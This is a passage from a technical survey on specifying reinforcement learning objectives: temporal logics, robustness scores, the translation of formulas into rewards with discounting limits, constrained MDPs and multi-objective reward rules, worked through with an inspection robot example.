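An automaton can check the signalling rule by alternating between two states, testing for a signal in one of them, and moving to a permanent failure state if the signal is missing. Computer scientists use Büchi automata to judge infinite trajectories. These automata accept a sequence if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The sets of sequences they accept are called omega-regular, and include everything LTL can express as well as rules such as "at every even step". According to *Specifying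 Robustness* (2013), Volker Diekert and Paul Gastin showed in 2008 that LTL has exactly the power of "counter-free" Büchi automata, which cannot keep track of odd and even. *Reasoning about Infinite Computations* states that LTL is equivalent to first-order logic over the natural numbers and their order, which cannot express "every other step".

One way to extend LTL is to let a formula introduce a hidden proposition that alternates between true and false, and require a signal whenever it is true. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) adopts a logic of this kind because plain LTL cannot express that something eventually happens at an odd position. But Wolper notes that hidden propositions make it enormously harder to decide whether any sequence satisfies a formula. The other way, Wolper's own, adds operators built from simple grammars and keeps that problem in the same complexity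 class as for plain LTL.

The practical loss is small. If the state includes a clock that shows odd or even, the rule "signal at every even step" becomes "always, if the clock is even, signal", which is ordinary LTL. The gap also vanishes for a robot with one state and a stationary policy. Such a robot signals with the same probability p at every step, so it satisfies both "signal at every even step" and "signal at every step" with probability 1 if p = 1 and 0 otherwise. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) narrows the gap further by showing that LTL can express every omega-regular property that is positional, meaning that a player with that property as a goal never needs memory to win a winnable game.

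The signalling rule shows that LTL is not simply a stronger language than reward machines, since a small reward machine can penalise a missed signal at an even step.

LTL also cannot express "always be able to return to the dock", because it does not describe the paths the robot could have taken. Graf (1984) compared a linear-time logic with a branching-time logic on the same class of systems and found that each could express a property that the other could not. Graf also proved that no linear-time logic is more expressive than the branching one, so a designer can't fix the problem by adding operators to LTL.

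### Giving formulas degrees

Signal temporal logic (STL) recovers some of the detail lost in a yes-or-no verdict by scoring how strongly a trajectory satisfies a formula. This score is called robustness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) presents the yes-or-no and robustness readings side by side.

| Formula | True if | Robustness |
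|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x is at least c | x − c |
| not φ | φ is false | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of the two |
| eventually φ, within a time window | φ is true at some time in the window | the largest value in the window |
| always φ, within a time window | φ is true throughout the window | the smallest value in the window |

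Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the stairwell for the next minute. Three deterministic robots come within 2 metres, 0.8 metres and 0.4 metres of it. Their robustness scores are 1.5, 0.3 and −0.1, which rank all three in strict order. Subramani and colleagues leave STL out of their comparison because it is equivalent to LTL in discrete time. The equivalence holds when formulas are only true or false, but the three-policy limit does not apply to an objective based on average robustness.

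A robustness value can still be used to tell whether a formula is true or false. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) calls a robustness measure sound if it is positive exactly when the formula is true. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking systems as they run, defines the satisfaction probability as the probability that robustness is positive, and estimates it from sampled trajectories.

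Averaging the scores is riskier. If one policy always scores 0.2 and another scores 3 in 40 per cent of runs and −0.5 in the rest, the second has the higher average, 0.9, although it breaks the rule in most runs. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfaction instead of expected robustness. They account for the margin by assuming that random disturbances affect each measurement, so a robot that clears the limit by a centimetre is less likely to succeed than one that clears it by a metre. In their simulated experiments, this produced higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness than existing methods that used robustness as the reward.

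Taking the smallest value also discards information. A robot that comes within 0.8 metres of the stairwell once scores the same as one that stays at that distance for the whole minute. If the formula also requires a battery level above 20 per cent, the score is the smaller of a distance and a percentage, so changing the units can change which robot ranks higher. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) mentions several other ways in the literature to score a formula.

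Robustness is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the history. If the robot has already come within 0.8 metres, being more careful later cannot raise its score above 0.3. Halfway through the minute, we can only give an interval of scores that are still possible. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such intervals, and point out that when a formula covers a whole episode, its value at any single step gives little information about the outcome.

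Some methods restrict the logic to make it manageable. The BarrierNet controllers leave out "or", "until" and nested operators such as "eventually always", which rules out recurrence conditions. Using robustness also doesn't remove the jump at zero. If "always" covers all future time, a robot that enters the stairwell with any probability above 0 will eventually enter it, and its score will reflect that entry however small the probability was.

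Discounting makes the score depend on when things happen. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), a discounted "eventually" scores less the longer the robot takes. With a factor of 0.9 per step, reaching A after three steps scores 0.73 and after ten steps 0.35, which suits "reach A soon". But a discounted "never enter the stairwell" barely penalises a fall in the distant future, so the score no longer jumps between never falling and falling very late. If every operator is discounted, as in an earlier logic that the paper discusses, a designer can no longer write an ordinary "eventually". *Discounting in LTL* avoids this by keeping the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones.

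These logics are harder to compute with. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) reports that adding an operator for the average of two scores makes it undecidable whether a system's score reaches a given threshold. In 2023, according to *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, nobody knew whether an algorithm could always find a policy for discounted LTL in a Markov decision process.

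Adalat and Belardinelli work with finite trajectories and give every proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a degree v into 1 − v, and "and" takes the smaller degree. Oddly, if "the battery is full" has degree 0.5, so does "the battery is full and not full". Rewards based on these degrees give the agent feedback before it has completed the task. In their experiments, such rewards did at least as well as true-or-false rewards, and better in some environments. But because the trajectories are finite, the language again cannot express "keep visiting both sites for ever".

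A designer who wants to require endless behaviour and also grade how well it is done can combine a true-or-false formula with a separate reward. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies how to find policies that maximise a discounted reward under an LTL specification. For example, the formula can require the robot to keep visiting both sites forever, while the reward favours policies that use less battery.

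## Turning temporal formulas into rewards, and what is lost

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise expected return, so a designer usually has to translate a formula into rewards before a robot can learn from it. The translation works if the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For formulas about endless behaviour, whether it works can depend on facts about the environment that the learner doesn't know.

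### From formula to reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, break the usual method into four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads infinite sequences.
2. Run the automaton alongside the environment, so that the learner sees pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, as it would with a reward machine.
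3. Attach rewards to the pairs so that a high return roughly matches acceptance by the automaton.
4. Apply a standard algorithm such as Q-learning to the pairs.

The automaton for "keep visiting both sites forever" needs two states, "waiting for A" and "waiting for B". It moves to the second state when the robot reaches A and returns to the first when the robot reaches B. This return completes a round and is the accepting step. A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it contains infinitely many accepting steps.

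"Eventually always at A" is harder because nothing in the trajectory so far shows whether the robot's current stay at A is its last. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which allow choices only up to a certain point. Here the only choice amounts to declaring that the robot will never leave A again, which the learner does through an extra action. After the declaration, every step at A is accepting and leaving A is a permanent failure.

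The learner has to make the automaton's choices without knowing how later chance events will turn out, so only some automata with choices are suitable. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that with a "good-for-MDPs" automaton, the best achievable probability of satisfying the formula is the same on pairs of environment and automaton states as in the original environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses such automata for tasks that never end.

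The designer still has to decide how much reward an accepting step should earn. Hahn and colleagues showed that a fixed reward with ordinary discounting can make the wrong policy optimal. In their scheme, each accepting step ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the learner maximises the probability that the run ends this way. For a robot that completes infinitely many rounds, that probability is 1.

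Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. The first lets it make rounds forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise traps it at once. On the second, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in each round, so it is certain to break down eventually. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore 0.8 on the first route and 0 on the second. But with λ = 0.99, a run on the second route usually ends before the breakdown, so the route scores 0.91. The first route ranks higher only if λ is above about 0.996. If breakdowns happen once in a million rounds, λ has to exceed about 0.999996.

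Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors instead. An accepting step earns 1 − γ₁ and multiplies everything later by γ₁. Any other step earns nothing and multiplies everything later by γ₂, which is closer to 1. Counted from the end of a round, a robot that completes a round every n steps scores

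(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂ⁿ⁻¹).

With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, a robot that takes 10 steps per round scores 0.92 and one that takes 100 scores 0.51, although both satisfy the formula with certainty. The gap closes as both factors approach 1, provided γ₂ approaches it much faster than γ₁.

Both schemes provably find the best policy once their parameters are close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues point out, and the learner doesn't know those. People using the scheme of Hahn and colleagues set λ to a large default value and hope it is large enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* argues that methods with guarantees remain impractical for two reasons. It is unclear how to choose such parameters, and the methods need too much data.

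### How discounting reverses the order

The same problem arises with "eventually at A" and the simplest reward, 1 on arrival. Suppose one policy is certain to reach A but takes 100 steps. Another arrives after 5 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives. The first policy is more likely to satisfy the formula, with probability 1 compared with 0.9. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the second has the higher expected return, 0.9 × 0.99⁴ (about 0.86) compared with 0.99⁹⁹ (about 0.37).

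Discounting ranks the policies correctly only if γ⁹⁹ > 0.9γ⁴, or γ⁹⁵ > 0.9, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.9989. If the certain route takes 1,000 steps, even 0.999 is too low.

| Discount factor | Certain, 100 steps | Certain, 1,000 steps | Probability 0.9, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.906 | 0.37 | 0.896 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.900 |

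In general, if the certain route takes d steps longer than a route that succeeds with probability p, the certain route has the higher expected return only if γ exceeds p^(1/d). This threshold approaches 1 as d grows, so for any discount factor fixed in advance, a long enough delay gives the risky route the higher expected return. A designer with a map can calculate a safe value. Without one, she can try 0.999999, but the return then gives substantial weight to about a million steps, and the learner may need extremely long runs to estimate it.

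An owner might well prefer the policy that arrives after 5 steps. If so, "eventually at A" was not what she meant. She would do better to state how much delay she would accept for a higher chance of success than to leave that trade-off to a discount factor chosen for technical reasons.

### Why a cleverer reward doesn't help

Alur and colleagues prove that no other discounted reward solves the problem. They ask for a translation that produces a reward from the states, actions, labels and formula, such that every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. No such translation to discounted reward machines exists for "eventually at A".

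To see why, imagine that the robot can take a lift to A or wait at a door.

- If the lift always works and the door never opens, the reward must favour the lift by some margin.
- Now let the lift trap the robot very occasionally, and let the door open with a tiny probability at each step.
- Waiting now reaches A with probability 1, so the formula favours the door.
- For as long as discounting leaves the rewards any noticeable weight, the door almost certainly stays shut. The expected returns have therefore barely changed, and the reward still favours the lift.

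Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. A lift that fails once in a thousand trips scores 0.999, and a door that opens once in a million steps scores about 0.0001. The proof doesn't require the reward machine to have finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the robot's entire history.

A designer who knows the environment can choose a reward that makes almost any single policy optimal. But Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward works for all transition probabilities, even when it only has to get the best policy right and not the whole ordering of policies.

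Alur and colleagues also consider translations that modify the environment, for example by adding automaton states or random endings. Training usually produces only nearly optimal policies, and in the stairwell example, a policy can come very close to the highest return and still have no chance of satisfying "never enter". They show that if each step in the modified environment uses at most one step of the real one, no translation of "never" formulas into discounted rewards can ensure that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. They left open whether removing that limit would help, but note that simulating an environment without it might be very slow.

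### What a finite amount of data can guarantee

An agent could learn directly from the formula, without rewards, but the amount of data then becomes a problem. The standard guarantee is that a learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy scores within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must also be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. For discounted rewards, there are algorithms that meet this standard in every finite environment.

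Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if its truth can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. "Reach A within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually at A", "never enter the stairwell" and "keep visiting both sites for ever" do not.

Their argument uses two environments that look the same. Each is a building with a red and a green button in the lobby. In the first building, each press of the red button sends the robot to A with probability p, and each press of the green button drops it into a locked cellar with probability p. Otherwise a press does nothing. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. A robot that always presses the correct button reaches A with probability 1.

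Until some press has an effect, the learner can't tell which building it is in. Nor can it hedge, because any policy's probabilities of reaching A in the two buildings add up to 1. All N presses do nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the learner is then no better than a guess in at least one of the buildings. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

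With δ = 0.1, that is 16 presses for p = 0.1, about 1,600 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough.

A deadline limits how much the robot loses by not knowing which button is right. If it has 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button gives it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching A, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by about 0.0001. Without the deadline, the same mistake lowers that probability from 1 to 0.

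The argument extends to every formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such formula has a trajectory that repeats a loop forever, and the verdict could still be reversed after any number of repetitions. For "never enter the stairwell", the loop consists of standing beside the stairwell. Yang and colleagues build two environments around the loop. One action triggers a rare exit from the loop in the first environment, and the other action does so in the second. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "never" formulas and report that the proof adapts to "eventually" formulas.

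Yang and colleagues also tested published algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, on the two-button problem. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate eventually rose from 0 towards 1, but the number of samples needed to reach 90 per cent grew steeply as p fell. A second problem, adapted from an earlier case study, gave the same pattern. The experiments confirm that real algorithms are subject to the limit, but they don't show how often practical environments contain such rare and decisive events. Alur and colleagues observe that these algorithms often work well, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that the theory doesn't account for.

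The simplest way around the problem is to set a deadline, if the owner can accept one. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents receive a reward at the end of a run if a formula about the finite trajectory is true. The expected undiscounted reward then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. If every run has the same length, discounting multiplies all the scores by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. If runs stop on success, discounting again favours faster success.

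After training, the same method stops updating the policies and estimates their success rates from new runs. By a standard bound on sampling error, 738 runs are enough to estimate one policy's success probability to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the environment. The estimate does not show whether a better policy exists.

### Averaging over the long run, with memory

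Limit-average reward is unaffected by delay. Alur and colleagues prove that, with a little memory, it matches the probability of satisfying the formula in every environment, both for "eventually at A" and for "never enter the stairwell".

Recurrence formulas, such as "always eventually at A", are harder to turn into rewards. Suppose one robot is certain to visit A once in every million steps, and another has a 99 per cent chance of staying at A for ever and otherwise never gets there. The first robot does better on the formula. But if a reward machine's only inputs are labels such as "at A", the first robot's average reward is almost the same as that of a robot that never visits A. Alur and colleagues use this idea to prove that no single machine of this kind works in all environments. They left open whether a machine built for a particular list of states and actions could succeed.

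In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove that a temporal formula can be turned into a long-run average reward. The reward needs memory, because otherwise one-off events, such as a car's single visit to a petrol station in their example, don't affect the average.

Le and colleagues first explain their construction for a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For "keep visiting both sites for ever", the designer picks out loops that satisfy the formula and have exactly one permitted action in each state. The robot gets a long-run average reward of 1 only if it eventually commits to one of these loops. Giving a reward of 1 for every step in a region where the robot could make rounds for ever would fail, because a robot that sits in the dock would also collect it. The full construction works even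 if the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible.

A policy that maximises the translated reward is also optimal for the formula, but the translation does not preserve the full ranking of policies. For example, a robot that makes its rounds by a different route satisfies the formula with certainty but gets a lower average reward than one on the chosen loop. If training stops early, the reward may therefore favour the worse of two imperfect policies.

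Le and colleagues also show that a learner can approach the best policy by solving a sequence of discounted problems. This settled the open question of whether any algorithm converges for all LTL formulas, but it sets no limit on how long the learner needs to find a good policy, and the result of Yang and colleagues rules out a limit that holds for all environments. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for having no implementation and for tying convergence to a series of discount factors, which does not show when the optimal policy appears.

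### Assuming a fact about the environment

A learner that knows the probability of the rarest transition can tell how long to keep looking for it. Perez and colleagues use a related quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the robot eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps within which the robot has visited every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For the whole environment, they take the largest T over all deterministic policies of this kind. In the two-button problem, T grows as p shrinks.

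Their algorithm keeps an estimated map. It treats any action the robot has tried too few times in a state as if it led straight to success, so the best policy on the map keeps trying unfamiliar actions. The robot follows that policy for T steps, updates the map and repeats. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an unfamiliar action within T steps. With high probability, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities.

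The guarantee is only as good as the value of T. If the designer knows a minimum transition probability p_min and the number of states |S|, Perez and colleagues give the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.1, this is about 240,000 steps with four states and about 600 billion with ten. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but a designer who relies on the bound can't take advantage of that.

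Palasamudram and colleagues avoid having to know p_min by guessing it. They work with "eventually" formulas, to which other LTL formulas can be reduced. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. After enough stages, the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best, so a policy within that error has to be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails only finitely often and, from some stage on, produces only optimal policies.

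This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because an outside observer can't tell when that stage has been reached. The worst-case bound is of little practical use. For a building with four places, four actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it guarantees only that the gap is large enough by stage 147.

The experiments were much more encouraging. Palasamudram and colleagues ran 9 standard benchmarks 10 times each, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The policy's success rate settled at a median stage of 2. The bounds on the best possible success rate began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had a good policy long before having evidence that it was good. The program included practical adjustments, and on at least one benchmark the best possible success rate was 0, so every policy was optimal. The algorithm also has to build a model of the environment,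 and Palasamudram and colleagues regard a version that doesn't need a model as the critical step towards practical use.

### Discounting the logic itself

The designer can instead change what the formula means. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each temporal operator a constant probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually at A" then means that the robot reaches A before the operator expires, and "never enter the stairwell" means that the robot stays out of the stairwell until the operator expires.

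If operators expire with probability 0.01 per step, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the stairwell at each step scores about 0.9999 instead of 0. The score no longer jumps when the risk changes from zero to almost zero, so a learner can approximate it from finite data.

But the expiry probability acts as a discount. In the earlier example, the policy that is certain to reach A in 100 steps scores about 0.37 and the one that has a 90 per cent chance of reaching it in 5 scores about 0.86, the reverse of their order under the original formula. Littman and colleagues designed the language so that one specification would carry over between environments. The wording does carry over, but a 1 per cent expiry rate gives the robot about 100 steps on average, which may be more than enough in a small building but far too few in a large one.

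Discounted LTL, a related logic in which later events count for less, also tolerates small errors in the transition probabilities. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* uses this tolerance to give a PAC algorithm that needs no extra facts about the environment. It also shows how to translate a formula whose operators all share one discount factor into a finite reward machine, from which standard algorithms for discounted rewards can learn. In that case, discounted LTL gives the designer a more convenient notation for objectives that she could also have written as a reward machine.

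## Limits on cost and several objectives at once

A temporal formula is true or false of a single trajectory, so it does not directly express a limit on expected battery use, which is an average over many trajectories. The inspection robot's owner also wants good service for whichever of two clients is served worse, and this requires a separate reward function for each client. Designers tend to try combining these rewards into one, and the conditions under which that works can be stated exactly.

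### The best policy within a budget

Suppose the robot chooses between two routes each morning. On the fast route it completes 10 inspections and uses 5 units of battery, and on the slow route it completes 4 and uses 1. The owner allows an average of 3 units a day.

A robot that takes the fast route with probability p averages 4 + 6p inspections and 1 + 4p units. The budget limits p to at most ½, so the best policy takes each route with probability ½ and averages 7 inspections. A robot that cannot randomise must take the slow route every day and averages 4 inspections.

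This is a small case of constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer asks for the policy that

maximises J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Jₙ(π) ≥ θₙ.

Each Jᵢ is the expected return of a separate reward function, and each θᵢ is a limit. A cap on a cost has the same form with the signs reversed.

The obvious way to get back to a single reward is to charge the robot a price for each unit of battery.

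| Price per unit | Fast route | Slow route | Coin toss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Fast |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | All tie |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Slow |

Below 1.5 the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget, while above 1.5 it always takes the slow route and leaves most of the budget unused. At exactly 1.5 every mixture of the two routes is optimal, including both the coin toss and taking the fast route every day.

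The right penalty on battery use gives the value of the best policy, though it doesn't identify the policy. With a penalty of 1.5 per unit, no policy scores more than 2.5, so any policy's inspections are at most 2.5 plus 1.5 times its battery use. Within the budget, that is at most 2.5 + 4.5 = 7. The coin toss reaches 7, so no policy within the budget can do better.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Csaba Szepesvári, explains the general problem. He credits the main results to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Every ordinary reward function has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem, as here, then no single reward on the same states and actions can make only the right policies optimal. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays all three with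 equal probability, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she has no reason to play the same mix, the only strategy he couldn't exploit.

In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a reward function that stays fixed over time can't always express goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action. Such goals include constrained problems and learning to imitate a demonstrator. The result doesn't rule out a reward that changes during training, which many learning algorithms for constraints use.

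### Which limit did the owner mean?

The coin-tossing robot uses more than 3 units on half of all days. That is fine if the owner is worried about her electricity bill, but if the battery holds only 3 units, the robot will run out of charge on half its trips. She might have had at least three different limits in mind.

| Limit | Share of days on the fast route | Average inspections |
|---|---|---|
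| Average use of at most 3 units | 50% | 7 |
| At most a 10% chance of using more than 3 units | 10% | 4.6 |
| Never more than 3 units on any day | 0% | 4 |

A designer can write all three as constraints on averages, because a probability is also an average. She gives each day a cost of 1 if the robot uses more than 3 units of energy and 0 otherwise, then limits its average to 0.1, or to 0 for a strict daily limit. On a real route, the state must then include the energy used so far.

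### Randomness, memory and starting points

For limits on averages, the robot doesn't need to remember anything beyond the environment's current state. Any history-dependent policy can be replaced by a stationary one with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the stationary policy chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to that state. The two policies have the same expected return under every reward function, so they meet the same limits. Gamble, from the first example, splits its discounted visits to the Hall evenly between staying and going, so this construction turns it into the coin-tossing policy Hesitate.

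With an ordinary reward, some policy is best from every starting state. Under a constraint, the best policy can depend on the starting distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which a robot starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. The robot must maximise one reward while a second reward averages at least 0. Starting on the right gives it 1 under both rewards. On the left it can stay, which gives 0 under both, or move, which gives 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

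| Chance of starting on the left | Best probability of moving when on the left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

The starts on the right build up an allowance that the robot uses on the left. Bowling and colleagues objected to this because what the robot should do on the left then depends on starts that didn't happen. It is also a practical hazard, because a robot trained with one mix of starting points and deployed with another may break its limit even though the building hasn't changed.

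Some owners will not accept a robot that chooses actions at random. The essay mentions a website that shows different things to different customers at random, which is hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for. But without randomness, the robot may earn much less reward (here 4 instead of 7), and finding out whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard.

The proof expresses a known NP-hard problem as a constrained one. The known problem is to find a tour that visits every place exactly once and returns to the start. Take four places, a discount factor of ½ and a reward of 1 whenever the robot leaves the dock. A robot that returns to the dock every m steps has a return of 1/(1 − ½ᵐ), which is 1.33 for m = 2, 1.14 for m = 3 and 1.07 for m = 4. Under a deterministic stationary policy, a robot that visited any other place twice before reaching the dock would repeat the same loop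 forever and never get back. A return of exactly 16/15, about 1.07, therefore means that the robot makes a full tour, and a constrained problem can require that return by setting both a lower and an upper limit of 16/15. A quick way to check whether some deterministic stationary policy meets such limits would also be a quick way to solve the tour problem, so the check is NP-hard too.

Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach 16/15 without a tour. For instance, a robot might return every two steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise never return. The designer can find the best randomised policy with a linear program over occupancy measures, where each limit adds one linear inequality. This method requires all the limits to use the same discount factor. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that with many different discount factors, checking whether a policy can meet all the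 limits is NP-hard again.

### Learning with a moving price

The linear program requires a map. A learner without one can adjust the penalty as it goes, raising it when the robot is over budget and lowering it when the robot is under budget.

Whether the policy settles depends on how quickly it adjusts relative to the Lagrange multiplier. If the policy adjusts quickly and the multiplier slowly, the robot switches entirely to the fast route when the multiplier is slightly below 1.5. This puts it over budget, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 1.5, the robot switches entirely to the slow route, and the multiplier falls again. The policy keeps alternating between the two routes and never settles on choosing each with probability ½. If the multiplier adjusts quickly and the policy slowly, the policy moves towards the slow route only while it is over budget, and settles near ½.

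*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows both outcomes in a simulation with one state and two actions, where only the slowly updated quantity converged. Szepesvári wrote in 2020 that nearly all papers with this kind of two-speed algorithm updated the Lagrange multiplier slowly, when they should have updated the policy slowly. He was also worried that the better version oscillated and converged slowly on such a simple problem, and he knew of no complete analysis of that version.

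A designer who has only the version that swings between routes can still use it in this example. The Lagrange multiplier stays near 1.5 only because the robot's battery use averages 3 over time, so the robot has spent about half its time on each route. Saving the successive policies and picking one at random each morning gives the right mixture, even though none of them is right on its own.

### What several limits can and cannot separate

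Limits can also define a task with nothing to maximise. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when lower bounds on several expected returns allow all of a designer's acceptable policies and none of the unacceptable ones.

This solves the either-or task (photograph one site and scan the other), which no single reward could express. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of scans is 4.74 or 5.26 for the two acceptable policies, 0 for the policy that only photographs and 10 for the one that only scans. Miura's solution in effect requires this number to be between 2 and 8. It uses two reward functions, one that counts scans and one that counts them negatively, each with its own lower bound.

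But a robot that tosses a fair coin at each site to decide between photographing and scanning averages 5 scans, so it passes, although it often uses the same method at both sites. Tightening the bounds doesn't help. The coin-tossing robot's occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so each of its expected returns is halfway between theirs, and it meets any bounds that they both meet.

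Miura proves that suitable rewards and bounds exist if and only if no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a mixture of those of acceptable policies. In the proof, each bound divides the space of occupancy measures with a flat surface and keeps one side. If an unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is not such a mixture, a single bound can exclude it while keeping every acceptable policy, so the designer uses one bound for each unacceptable policy.

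If all the policies in question are deterministic, the condition holds whenever no acceptable policy shares its occupancy measure with an unacceptable one. This is because a deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the space of occupancy measures, and a corner is never a mixture of other points. Several bounds can therefore express every such set of deterministic policies.

A single reward with a single bound can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones exactly when no mixture of the acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of the unacceptable ones. This is the same standard as range acceptance. The either-or task fails this standard because an equal mixture of its two acceptable policies is also an equal mixture of its two unacceptable ones.

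In practice, the designer may need too many bounds. Miura guarantees only that the designer needs no more bounds than there are unacceptable policies, and there can be millions of these, although one bound often rules out many at once. Miura gives no algorithm for checking the condition. The result also covers only which policies are acceptable, not how to rank them.

### Rules for ranking several rewards

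To rank every policy, the designer needs a rule for comparing lists of expected returns. Skalse and Abate define four rules besides the weighted sum and work out when an ordinary reward can replace each one.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | By w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ | Always |
| Lexicographic | By J₁, then by J₂ if J₁ ties, and so on | All the rewards rank policies the same way, the opposite way or not at all |
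| Max-min | By the smallest of J₁, …, Jₖ | The same reward gives the smallest return for every policy |
| Counting limits | By how many of the limits Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ the policy meets | No limit separates any two policies |
| Constraint | By J₂ if J₁ ≥ c, and by J₁ below that | The two rewards rank policies the same way, or the limit separates no policies |

Another exception to the max-min row applies when all the rewards rank policies the same way. Their minimum then gives the same ranking, even if the smallest reward is not the same one for every policy.

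The rules give different answers to the demand about two clients. Suppose the robot can serve only client A, serve only client B, or split its time between them and lose some of it to travelling. It can also toss a coin in the morning to choose one client for the whole day.

| Policy | Average for A and B | Equal weights | Smaller average | Limits of 1 met | Average of the smaller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
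| Serve A | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Serve B | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

No positive weights make sharing the best policy. If A's weight w₁ is at least as large as B's weight w₂, serving A scores 4w₁, while sharing scores 1.5(w₁ + w₂), which is at most 3w₁. If B's weight is larger, serving B beats sharing for the same reason. Two equal negative weights would put sharing first among these policies, but a robot that inspects nothing would score even higher. Max-min ranks the coin toss highest, since each client can expect two inspections. Sharing ranks first only in the last column, where the owner takes the smaller count on each day and then averages over days.

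### Why a single reward has to be a weighted sum

By the theorem of Skalse and Abate mentioned earlier, if no weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces the ordering, no other single reward does either, even one with bonuses unrelated to either client. The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. The ordering depends only on the list J₁, …, Jₖ. Two policies with the same list tie, so the single reward R must give them the same expected return.
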